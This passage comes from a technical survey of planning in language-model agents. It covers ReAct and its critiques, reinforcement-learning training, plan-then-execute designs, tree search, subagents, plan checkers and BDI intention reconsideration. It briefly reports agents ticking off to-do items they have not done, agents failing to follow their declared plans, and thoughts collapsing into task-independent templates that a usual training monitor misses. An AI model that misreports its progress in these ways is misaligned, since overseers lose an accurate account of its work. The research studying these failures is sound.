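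The gains were larger on the longer tasks. In the text game ALFWorld, an agent does household jobs, such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. A game can have more than 50 locations and take more than 50 steps. For each of six types of job, the researchers wrote three worked examples and made six prompts, each with two of the examples in a particular order. Across the prompts, ReAct completed an average of 57% of 134 new games. Even its worst result, 48%, beat the best acting-only result and the 37% scored by BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of job. But changing only the choice and order of examples changed ReAct's score by up to 23 points.

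WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million items, where the agent has to buy a product that meets a customer's requirements. ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

In another ALFWorld test, the researchers limited the thoughts to the current goal and subgoal, leaving out any reasoning about where objects might be or whether a subgoal was complete. The best score fell from 71% to 53%, which suggests that the content of the thoughts mattered for PaLM.

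### Whether the thoughts did the work

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) questioned this in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They ran newer models on ALFWorld with the original code and changed only the worked examples. One version combined all of an example's thoughts into a single thought at the start. Another replaced the thoughts with placebo phrases that had no information about the task, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. A third kept the thoughts but took both examples from a different type of household task.

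| Model | Original ReAct prompt | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Examples from another job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 30% | 6.6% |

Moving the thoughts to the start helped all three OpenAI models, and placebo thoughts did them little or no harm. Using examples from a different job sharply lowered every model's performance, even though the jobs share most of their actions. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were copying from similar examples and that the reasoning contributed little.

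Their results for Claude Opus don't fit this conclusion. It had the highest score of the four models with the original ReAct prompt, and placebo thoughts cut that score from 56.6% to 30%. Because of the cost, the researchers tested Claude and GPT-4 on only 60 games each. With so few games, chance could easily explain GPT-4's 13-point gain with placebo thoughts, but it is unlikely to explain Claude's loss of nearly 27 points. The content of the thoughts therefore seems to have mattered for one of the four models.

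*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a longer version of the study, added an acting-only prompt, which leaves out the thoughts. A second version of GPT-4 solved 70.0% of the games without thoughts and only 26.7% with them. Claude Opus did better with thoughts, solving 56.6% of the games compared with 43.3% without them, but it did worse with placebo thoughts than with none. The study also tested the models on WebShop, but none succeeded more than 8% of the time with any prompt, which is too low to compare the prompts.

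Some of these scores may reflect output format more than planning. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o failed every ALFWorld game with every prompt because it put explanations before its commands, and the software couldn't read commands in that format. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports a 48.0% success rate for GPT-4o on ALFWorld, also from prompting alone, but in a different test set-up.

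Bhambri and colleagues point out that the thoughts could be moved to the start because nothing in an ALFWorld house changes unless the agent changes it. The delivery robot's building can change without the robot's involvement, so if the robot did all its reasoning in the mailroom at 14:35, it couldn't take account of a corridor that closed at 14:40. Agents that write a whole plan before acting need some way to revise it. The agents in the study also still received an observation after every action, whatever the researchers did to their thoughts. The results therefore cast doubt on the value of reasoning between actions in this game, but not on the value of choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one.

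### From worked examples to training

Yao and colleagues had already found that training could replace some of the prompting. On HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods for the smaller PaLM models, which couldn't learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. They then trained these models on 3,000 ReAct runs that had reached correct answers. After this training, the model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did better than the 62-billion-parameter model did with any of the four prompting methods.

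Other researchers later trained models on larger collections of tool-use records, then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of this work, calls reasoning combined with tool use a baseline feature of advanced agentic models.

The ReAct loop needs little change for this. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) states the aim of training as maximising

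J(π) = E[R(y)]

where y is a whole run of thoughts, actions and observations, and the reward R(y) depends on whether the final answer is correct. No one has to write a model thought. If a run succeeds, training makes everything the model wrote in it more likely, including the thoughts.

One common method compares several runs of the same task. Suppose the model plays one household game eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, so the reward for each successful run is 0.75 above average and the reward for each failed run is 0.25 below. These differences, called advantages, determine how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did in each run.

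Comparing only whole runs treats every step of a run alike, although a successful run may contain bad steps. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison between steps taken in the same situation, whether in different runs or at different times in one run. In a WebShop example, one run opens the wrong product from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. Another run clicks to the next page of results and fails. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, so the method ranks opening the right product first, opening the wrong one second and going to the next page last. Feng and colleagues report gains of more than 12% on ALFWorld and 9% on WebShop over a method that compares only whole runs.

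Trained models do far better on these two tests than prompted ones. In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, scores 90.1% on ALFWorld and 71.5% on WebShop after training. With only a ReAct prompt, it scored 12.8% and 11.3%. These prompted scores come from earlier reports, so the conditions may not match exactly, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Even Qwen3.5-397B, a model more than 250 times the size, has a WebShop success rate of only 17.2% when prompted, according to *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

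### The loop in a coding agent

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, described earlier, run a loop much like ReAct's. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from the Chinese company MiniMax on its models for coding and office work, explains in detail how the company trained them to run such a loop.

On each turn the model receives the history Hₜ and writes reasoning rₜ and a tool call aₜ. The harness runs the call and adds all of this, together with the result oₜ, to the history:

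Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + (rₜ, aₜ) + oₜ

This is the ReAct loop with reasoning and tool calls in separate fields, so the harness doesn't have to guess which is which.

MiniMax trained the models in two stages. In the first, they learned from runs that alternated reasoning, actions and observations, which MiniMax had generated in large numbers and filtered for quality. The second stage was reinforcement learning. For a bug-fixing task, the model worked on a copy of a real software project, and its fix had to pass the tests that the bug had caused to fail as well as those that had passed before. The reward also depended on speed, penalised badly formed tool calls and favoured well-structured reasoning. The company reports that its training system has worked with hundreds of harnesses, so the model doesn't learn the loop from one fixed prompt.

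Keeping earlier reasoning in the history made a difference. MiniMax (2025) compared its M2 model's scores with earlier thoughts kept and with earlier thoughts deleted before each new turn:

| Test | Thoughts kept | Thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
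| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |

Many users had been deleting the thoughts unintentionally because a widely used OpenAI interface couldn't send them back to the model. The effect on bug fixing was small, perhaps because the edited files and test results already hold much of what the agent needs to know. However, in MiniMax's own later web-search tests, the harness dropped all the model's earlier replies and tool results once they filled more than 30% of the maximum context.

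### How far training answers the challenge

Training removes the dependence on worked examples in the prompt, which was the most damaging finding of the 2024 study, but the model may still depend on having seen similar tasks. Researchers trained and tested the small Qwen models on the same kinds of household jobs and shopping requests, so training may have supplied the similar examples that the prompt used to contain. *Aligning to What?* describes a related problem at MiniMax. The developers first assumed that a model trained with more tools would learn to handle unfamiliar ones, but they came to see generalisation as coping with changes throughout the agent's surroundings.

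It is harder to tell whether the content of the thoughts matters. MiniMax's comparison shows that its model uses its earlier thoughts, since it scores lower without them. But the model had learned to work with those thoughts available, so deleting them also puts it in an unfamiliar situation. MiniMax didn't try replacing them with placebo phrases, which would be the closest equivalent of the 2024 test.

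There is also evidence that training can make an agent's thoughts less meaningful. A reward based only on the final result reinforces a stock phrase that happened to come before a success just as it reinforces a thought that helped. *RAGEN* (2025) describes agents learning to choose between options with uncertain payoffs in a simple game. Early in training they reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean, but later their reasoning became repetitive.

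Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a version of this that is harder to notice. The thoughts still vary from one attempt to the next, but they no longer depend on the task. The researchers call this template collapse. With X for the context and Z for the thought, they split the variety in an agent's thoughts into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The last term, H(Z | X), measures how much the thoughts vary when the context stays the same, and developers often monitor it during training. I(X; Z) measures how much a thought reveals about its context. In template collapse, I(X; Z) falls towards zero while H(Z | X) stays high, so monitoring H(Z | X) alone does not detect the collapse.

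To estimate I(X; Z), the researchers took a thought and calculated the probability the model would assign to it in each of a set of contexts, for example 64. If thoughts depend on the task, a thought should usually be most probable in the context that produced it. After a complete collapse, this would happen only by chance, about once in 64 times. A measure of this kind had a modest correlation of 0.39 with the agents' final performance, while the usual measures of variety had slightly negative correlations.

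The researchers trace the collapse to tasks on which every attempt gets the same reward. If all eight attempts at a household game fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the game. The only training terms that still have an effect are those that keep the model's output varied and close to its original style, whatever the task. These terms push the thoughts towards text that would fit any task. When the researchers trained only on the tasks whose rewards differed most between attempts, the thoughts depended more on the task and the agents performed better.

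## Planning before acting: separate planners, search and subagents

A ReAct agent chooses one action at a time. It may write a plan as its first thought, but by step 40 that plan is far back in the context, and nothing in the loop prompts the model to return to it. Developers have tried four main ways to give the agent a lasting plan. The model can keep a to-do list, write a whole plan before acting, search through several courses of action, or hand parts of the task to other agents. None of these methods requires people to write a plan library, which a BDI agent needs.

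### A to-do list in the context

The model writes a list of steps for the task. The harness stores the list and keeps putting the current version back into the context during the run. After each step, the model can mark an item as done, add one or delete one. The delivery robot's list might contain loading the parcel, reaching room 12 and handing the parcel over. When the urgent request arrives at 14:45, the model can add it as a fourth item, so it doesn't have to find either job in an old message.

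The list can only influence the model, which may still skip an item or tick off one it hasn't done. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem. A model wrote a plan, and an ordinary ReAct agent using the same model then worked with the plan in its context. Software checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order, allowing other actions in between. On household jobs, software bugs and one of two sets of web tasks, only 12% to 45% of runs passed, depending on the model and the test.

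In the household game ALFWorld, agents followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Longer plans have more steps to miss, but if the chance of missing each step stayed the same, a rate of 43% on the shorter plans would fall only to about 30% on the longer ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because two people who judged 100 of the runs often disagreed with each other and with the software.

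### Writing the whole plan first

In plan-then-execute designs, the model writes all the steps before any tool runs, and software carries them out. One such design, ReWOO (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), has three parts. A planner receives the task, the available tools and some worked examples, and writes a list of tool calls. Each call has a label for its result, which later calls can use as a placeholder. Workers run the tools and fill in the placeholders. A solver, also a language model, reads the plan and the results and writes the answer.

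Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, turned such a plan into a dependency graph. Their system, LLMCompiler, starts each tool call as soon as the results it needs are ready, so calls that don't depend on each other run at the same time.

Suppose the front desk asks whether the delivery robot can carry the parcels for rooms 12, 14 and 16 in one trip, given a limit of 20 kg. The planner could write:

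```
$1 = look_up_weight(parcel_12)
$2 = look_up_weight(parcel_14)
$3 = look_up_weight(parcel_16)
$4 = add($1, $2, $3)
$5 = compare($4, 20)

$1 ──┐
$2 ──┼──> $4 ──> $5 ──> answer
$3 ──┘
```

A plain ReAct loop calls the model before each of the five tool calls and once more for the answer. Many newer models can request several tools in one turn, which saves two model calls. With the graph, the system calls the model once to write the plan and once to answer.

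| Design | Model calls | Rounds of tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 6 | 5 |
| ReAct with several tool calls per turn | 4 | 3 |
| Dependency graph | 2 | 3 |

The amount of text that the model reads differs even more, because ReAct sends the whole context again at every call. Let p be the number of tokens in the instructions, examples and task, s the number that each step adds, and n the number of tool calls. In a simplified version of the calculation by Xu and colleagues, the model reads

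ReAct: (n + 1)p + s·n(n + 1)/2

Plan-then-execute: 2p + ns

With p = 1,000, s = 200 and n = 5, this gives 9,000 tokens for ReAct and 3,000 for the planned version. The gap grows with the square of the number of steps, although many providers now charge less for text the model has already processed.

On six question-answering and reasoning tests with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average and scored 4.4 points higher. Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with a ReAct prompt improved to discourage repeated searches and early answers. On questions that compare two people or things, LLMCompiler took a little over half as long, with almost the same accuracy (62.0% against 62.5%). In the online shop WebShop, it raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 19.8% to 48.2%. Its plan opened every item on the results page, typically ten, while ReAct tended to buy before it had seen enough.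 Much of the gain seems to come from looking at more products, which a ReAct agent could also do.

One surprise can spoil the rest of a plan written in advance. If the barrier stops the robot, every later step that assumes it is in room 12 fails too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such plans as brittle for this reason. In some tasks the planner can't write the later steps in advance, because they depend on which of several partial solutions turns out best. LLMCompiler handles this by sending the results back to the planner, which writes a new graph. How often an agent replans is a separate design choice.

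The guide also describes a hybrid in which the model plans at a high level and runs a ReAct loop inside each step. The robot's plan would then include the step "reach room 12" but leave the choice of corridor until later, much as a BDI plan can include a subgoal without specifying how to achieve it.

A model may need training before it can use a plan well. *HiPER* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 8.3% to 2.9% when it was prompted to plan and then execute instead of following the ReAct format. After reinforcement learning in each format, the planning format scored higher, by 13.1 points with one training method and by 4.4 with the step-comparing method of Feng and colleagues.

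### Searching over possible actions

A plan-then-execute agent still follows one course of action at a time. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, let an agent try several and go back. Their method, LATS, needs a task, a model and an environment that can return to an earlier state. It builds a tree in which each node is a history of actions and observations, and repeats six operations:

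1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the most promising branch to its end.
2. Expansion: the model proposes several next actions, for example five, and the environment returns an observation for each.
3. Evaluation: the model scores each new node, and the program adds credit for actions that the model proposed more than once.
4. Simulation: the program continues from the best node until the attempt ends.
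5. Backpropagation: the result of the attempt updates the value of every node along the path.
6. Reflection: if the attempt failed, the model writes down what went wrong, and later attempts include this note in their context.

The search stops when an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. To select a branch, the program uses a formula that game-playing programs also use:

UCT(s) = V(s) + w·√(ln N(p) / N(s))

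V(s) is the estimated value of node s, N(s) is the number of visits to it, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent, and w sets how strongly the search favours less-visited branches. Suppose the program has visited a parent ten times, going to branch A eight times and branch B twice. A has an estimated value of 0.6 and B has 0.5. With w = 1, A scores 1.14 and B scores 1.57, so the program tries B next, even though A has the higher estimated value.

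On 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-3.5 got 32% right with ReAct, 38% with the best of 50 ReAct runs and 63% with LATS. But in this test the agent received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which an agent in ordinary use seldom gets. LATS got only 37% right without the model's own scores for the nodes, so it depends heavily on the model's judgement of unfinished work. On 50 WebShop tasks, LATS succeeded 38% of the time and the best of 30 ReAct runs succeeded 32% of the time, a difference of three tasks.

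The search also uses a lot of tokens and time. Each question that LATS answered correctly took about 173,000 tokens on average, and Kim and colleagues report that it took 1,066 seconds per task on WebShop, compared with 6 for ReAct. Some agents also can't go back to an earlier state. A programming agent can restore a saved copy of its files, but a robot that has driven to the barrier can't return to where things stood at 14:36, and an agent that has sent an email can't unsend it.

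### Handing subtasks to subagents

In the fourth design, a lead agent splits the task into parts and writes an instruction for a subagent to carry out each one. Each subagent runs its own loop in a fresh context and sends back a result, and the lead agent combines the results. The lead agent's context stays short because a subagent can read fifty documents and return one paragraph. Subagents can also work at the same time if their parts are independent.

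The separation also causes the typical failures. A subagent starts with only the information the lead agent gives it. If the lead agent asks for a route to room 12 but leaves out the 15:00 deadline, the subagent may return a route that arrives at 15:10. The lead agent may miss a subagent's mistake because it receives only the report, not the work behind it. Two subagents that change the same file may undo each other's changes.

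### Different structures with the same model

Testing whether such structures help requires holding the model constant, as Oota and colleagues did with three open models from 2026. They compared plain ReAct and ReAct with a plan in its context against four programs, each of which enforced a different kind of plan. The first followed a fixed plan, the second revised the rest of the plan after each step, and the third used a lead agent with workers. The fourth used a simpler kind of search than LATS: it carried out several complete plans separately and had a model choose the best run. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

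| Design | ALFWorld (household jobs) | WebArena (web tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Mind2Web (web tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 44.0% | 45.5% | 38.4% | 5.8% |
| ReAct with a plan in its context | 48.0% | 47.2% | 36.0% | 3.8% |
| Fixed plan | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 4.8% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 38.9% | 39.5% | 5.3% |
| Lead agent with workers | 84.0% | 53.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% |
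| Several plans, best run chosen | 91.8% | 58.0% | 40.0% | 5.7% |

Putting a plan in the context made little difference. Enforcing a single sequence of steps helped on ALFWorld but hurt on WebArena. The lead agent with workers did better than plain ReAct on three of the four tests, and for all three models it was the best design for fixing software bugs. Because the comparison changes the whole design at once, it doesn't show how much of this gain comes from splitting up the task and how much from using separate workers.

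An agent that tries several plans gets more attempts, which could explain its lead. To check, the researchers ran plain ReAct three times and had the same judge pick the best run. The agent that tried several plans still scored 12 to 38 points higher on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 points higher on WebArena.

Choosing a structure for a particular task is harder. When the models chose among the four kinds of plan, their choices worked no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. A language model's scores for plan quality on ALFWorld were also weak predictors of success, with a correlation of at most 0.18.

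*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects when it compared plain ReAct with two extensions. In one, the agent wrote itself short lessons after badly formed commands. In the other, a second copy of the model reviewed each action. Average success ranged from 19% to 23% across the three designs, but from 5% to 37% across the four models. Neither extension made the agent follow a plan, which may be why the results differ from those of Oota and colleagues. Together, the two studies suggest that structure helps most when software enforces it.

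It is unclear how far this applies to the strongest models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately used older models that were not trained in long reasoning, such as GPT-4o, and the other study used small or inexpensive ones. Weaker models may also gain more. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B had the lowest success rate of the three models with plain ReAct, and the lead agent with workers raised it from 11% to 60%.

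### Plain-language plans and formal plans

The form of a plan can also matter. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, had OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano plan 104 tasks on live websites, in plain English or in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its preconditions and effects. A PDDL plan for finding a cheap red T-shirt has three short steps: search for the shirt, filter by price, and select the top result.

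The PDDL plans averaged 4.4 steps, compared with 5.5 for the English plans and 3.0 for the human plans, which were based on experts' annotations. About 15% of the PDDL steps had no counterpart in the human plan, compared with 29% of the English steps. Even with the human plans, the agent completed only 36% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, so carrying out the steps was a bigger problem than choosing them.

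If the agent got stuck, it could explore and then write one new plan. The new plans resembled the human plans less but worked better.

| Human steps | English, before | English, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched exactly by one step | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Split into several steps | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |

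Both can be true because an exact match measures similarity to one particular plan, while subgoal completion measures whether the agent could carry out its own steps. Suppose a human plan has three steps, and the agent completes the first but fails at the second. Its new plan splits the second step into two that suit the actual website, and keeps the third. Only the third of the human steps has an exact match in the new plan, but the agent may complete every step of that plan.

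The researchers' instructions add to this effect, because an agent that judged it could salvage its old plan had to list only the remaining steps. Steps it had already completed would then count as missing, which fits the rise from 2.2% to 14.5% for PDDL, though it is unclear why the English plans show no such rise. Some of the improvement may also come from having a second attempt. A language model judged whether the agent had completed each subgoal, and its judgments matched the researchers' in 41 of the 50 cases they checked.

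The model wrote the plan first and then the PDDL preconditions and effects. It was instructed to make these consistent with the plan, so PDDL didn't give these agents an independent check on their plans.

### Who should check the plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the two critiques of ReAct discussed earlier, argues for checking a language model's plans with an external program. In his method, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan and the program either accepts it or rejects it with reasons. If the plan is rejected, the model tries again. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues trace the idea to experiments in which models made their plans worse by criticising them, while external checkers improved the plans.

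A checker is sound if it accepts only valid plans. With a sound checker, even a poor model can't get an invalid plan accepted, although it may never find a valid one. But somebody has to describe the actions and the starting situation, and the guarantee holds only if that description is accurate. If it leaves out the closure, the checker will approve a drive along the east corridor.

The argument combines the claim that models can't plan reliably on their own with a recommendation about design. Recent results have made much of that claim outdated. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new planning problems in PDDL and checked every answer with the validation program VAL. They also ran conventional planning programs on the same problems, giving each program up to 30 minutes per problem.

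| System | Problems solved | Solved with all names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. Replacing the names makes it harder for a model to rely on familiar words, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems after the change. (Its reasoning showed that it often still recognised the original puzzle in four of the eight types of problem.) These results also go against *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), which tested nine earlier models and concluded that they still needed conventional planners for consistent performance.

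The recommendation holds up better, because the best model failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and without VAL a user would have no guarantee that any particular plan worked. Corrêa and colleagues used the checker only to mark the answers, so their results don't show how many more problems the models would have solved if they had been given the errors and another try.

There is further reason to check an agent's actions when it chooses them one at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave models the same planning problems in two forms. In one, the model wrote a complete plan. In the other, a ReAct agent acted step by step and could inspect the current state at any time, but the run ended if it tried an action whose preconditions didn't hold. The agent could have written a full plan first and then carried it out, so this form didn't have to produce worse results.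 Yet GPT-4o's best result fell from 77.5% of the solvable problems with a complete plan to 40% when acting step by step. Across all the agents, only 7% of actions came after inspecting the current state anew, and about two-thirds of runs on solvable problems ended with an impossible action.

The second copy of the model that reviewed each action didn't help, because it had only the same history as the first. A sound checker in its place would have caught every impossible action before it happened, but it's unclear whether the agents would then have made progress. Some of the problems had no solution, and the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. A plan checker can't establish that a problem is unsolvable, because rejecting individual plans doesn't prove that no valid plan exists.

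## When to keep a plan and when to reconsider it

When the urgent request arrives at 14:45, the delivery robot could finish its delivery before looking at the request, or stop at once and compare the two jobs. It could also use a quick test to decide whether the request is worth considering.

### A cheap filter and an override

Bratman and colleagues built their design around such a test. Researchers later called the design IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. Cariani notes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the name does not appear in the 1988 article.

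In IRMA, a means-end reasoner proposes options for carrying out plans the agent already has, such as the two corridors that lead to room 12. An opportunity analyser proposes options when something in the world changes. A compatibility filter checks whether each option fits the agent's current plans. At the same time, a filter override checks whether the option meets a condition that the designer considers important enough to reopen a plan. The agent deliberates about an option only if it passes at least one of these tests.

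Suppose the urgent request is to take a first-aid kit from the mailroom to the workshop, and the robot's override lets through anything the front desk marks as urgent. If the kit can wait until 14:51, the job fits the current plan and the robot considers it in the ordinary way. If the kit has to leave at once, the robot would need to turn round and might deliver the parcel late. The filter detects this conflict, but the urgent mark triggers the override, so the robot weighs the two jobs. It may still decide to deliver the parcel first, because the override only makes it consider the request. A routine request to collect empty boxes at 14:48 would conflict with the plan and would not trigger the override, so the robot would not consider it.

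The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. For example, it could compare only times and places, and reject options that overlap with planned actions. A filter this simple will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" if it lets through options that conflict with the plan and "clogged" if it blocks options that don't.

The override can't be perfect either. If a quick test could identify exactly the options worth a change of plan, the agent could adopt them without deliberating. Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes with Rosie, an imaginary robot that sets out to fix a computer display by replacing its picture tube. They call Rosie cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider and bold when it keeps to its plan without reconsidering.

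| What Rosie finds | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Caution pays, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, because the comparison costs more than the repair saves |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Caution doesn't pay |
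| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Boldness pays |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | Boldness doesn't pay |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | Carries on | Boldness pays |

In the last case Rosie installs the worse tube. Bratman and colleagues argue that this is not a design flaw, because the deliberation needed to find out would have outweighed the benefit. A more sensitive override wastes more deliberation but misses fewer opportunities, so the right setting depends on the job. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever an alternative to replacing one turns up, even though this will sometimes waste time. An agent might also adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after a lot of fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after missed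 opportunities.

### When a commitment ends

IRMA leaves the override's conditions to the designer. Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies are more specific about what ends an intention. An agent with blind commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. With single-minded commitment, it also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible. With open-minded commitment, it also drops the intention if it no longer desires the outcome.

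If building work permanently closes both corridors, a blindly committed robot keeps trying to reach room 12, while a single-minded one gives up. If the corridors are open but the front desk no longer wants the parcel delivered, only the open-minded robot gives up.

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made the conditions for dropping a goal part of the definition of intention. They start from what they call a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal φ if

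BEL(¬φ) ∧ GOAL(◇φ), and it keeps GOAL(◇φ) until BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ)

Here ◇φ means φ will eventually be true, and □¬φ means it never will be. So the agent believes φ is not yet true, wants it to become true, and won't drop the goal until it believes φ is either achieved or impossible. This is close to single-minded commitment. Agent Communications Vault's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, a summary of the paper, adds irrelevance as a third reason to drop the goal. For example, a robot that wants to reach the lift only because room 12 is upstairs should drop that goal if the recipient comes down.

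The urgent request is not a reason to drop the delivery, because the parcel is neither delivered nor undeliverable. A robot with a persistent goal may put the parcel aside to carry the first-aid kit, but it has to keep the delivery as a goal. The definition doesn't specify which job the robot should do first, how often it should check whether its goal is still possible, or how often it should look for a better one.

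### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced a test environment for such questions in 1990. In Tileworld, an agent moves around a grid with obstacles and pushes tiles into holes, which are worth different numbers of points. New holes appear while it works. As Cariani describes, their agent used an IRMA filter with a numerical override. It reconsidered its target if

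points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v

A high v makes the agent bold, and v = −∞ makes it deliberate about every option. Cariani objects that the rule is tied to one game and one way of scoring. For instance, if the agent needs only a few more points to reach a target total, a small hole beside it may be better than a large one far away.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version of Tileworld in *Commitment and effectiveness of situated agents* (1991), removing the tiles so that the agent scored by walking to a hole. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the maximum possible score, and varied how fast the world changed and how long the agent took to make a plan. Bold agents finished their plan before reconsidering it, cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of steps.

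Bold agents did better than cautious ones when planning took a long time, because a cautious agent then keeps replanning and carries out little of each plan. When planning was quick and the world changed fast, cautious agents did as well as bold ones. But a bold agent that replanned early only when its target hole vanished did better than the more cautious agents in all these conditions. Its behavior is close to single-minded commitment, since it gives up a target it can no longer reach but doesn't look for better ones. A delivery robot that worked this way would respond to the 14:40 message about the east corridor and ignore news that didn't affect its route.

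Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* tested whether the result depended on using such a simple world, in which the agent had little to deliberate about. It added fuel that the agent had to replenish, stockpiles that it had to build, and tiles that earned more points in holes of the same shape. The experiment ran each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change 51 times. The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was modest, and it was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates.

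Commitment helped most when the world changed at a moderate rate. In a slow world, few new options arise and the agent has time to consider them all. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time for each, so filtering some out saves more time. In a very fast world, the agent completes only a small share of the possible tasks, and each good option it filters out matters more. Beyond a certain point, more commitment stopped helping.

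### Weighing the gain against the time

All these agents had a fixed policy. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent choose during the run whether to reconsider. They treated deliberation as one more action, with a benefit and a cost, following earlier work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. The alternative is the next step of the current plan. The agent should reconsider if

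B(d) − TC(|d|) > 0

B(d), the expected gain from deliberation d, is the value of the action the agent would choose afterwards minus the value of the next planned step. TC(|d|) is the value lost because deliberation takes time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that deliberation will lead the robot to carry the first-aid kit first, and that this would be worth 20 points more than finishing the delivery. Otherwise the robot will keep its plan and gain nothing. The expected gain from deliberating is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. If deliberation takes two minutes and each minute loses 2 points, the total loss is 4 points, so the robot should reconsider, even though it will probably keep its plan. If deliberation takes four minutes, the loss is 8 points, so the robot should continue its delivery without deliberating.

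Working out the expected gain exactly could take as long as deliberating. For Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge therefore used a rough substitute. The agent kept its target if

distance to the current hole < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes

The estimate is the number of holes that have probably appeared since the agent last deliberated. If the average distance is 12 squares and about three holes have appeared, the limit is 4 squares (again with invented numbers). An agent three squares from its hole continues, and one seven squares away reconsiders.

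They compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a 20-by-20 grid. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did best at every rate of change. The bold agent did better than the cautious one in slower worlds, but the cautious agent did better above a rate of about 28, on a scale that ran to 80. This differs from Pollack's result, perhaps because Pollack's committed agents could override their commitments for important options and their deliberation was harder.

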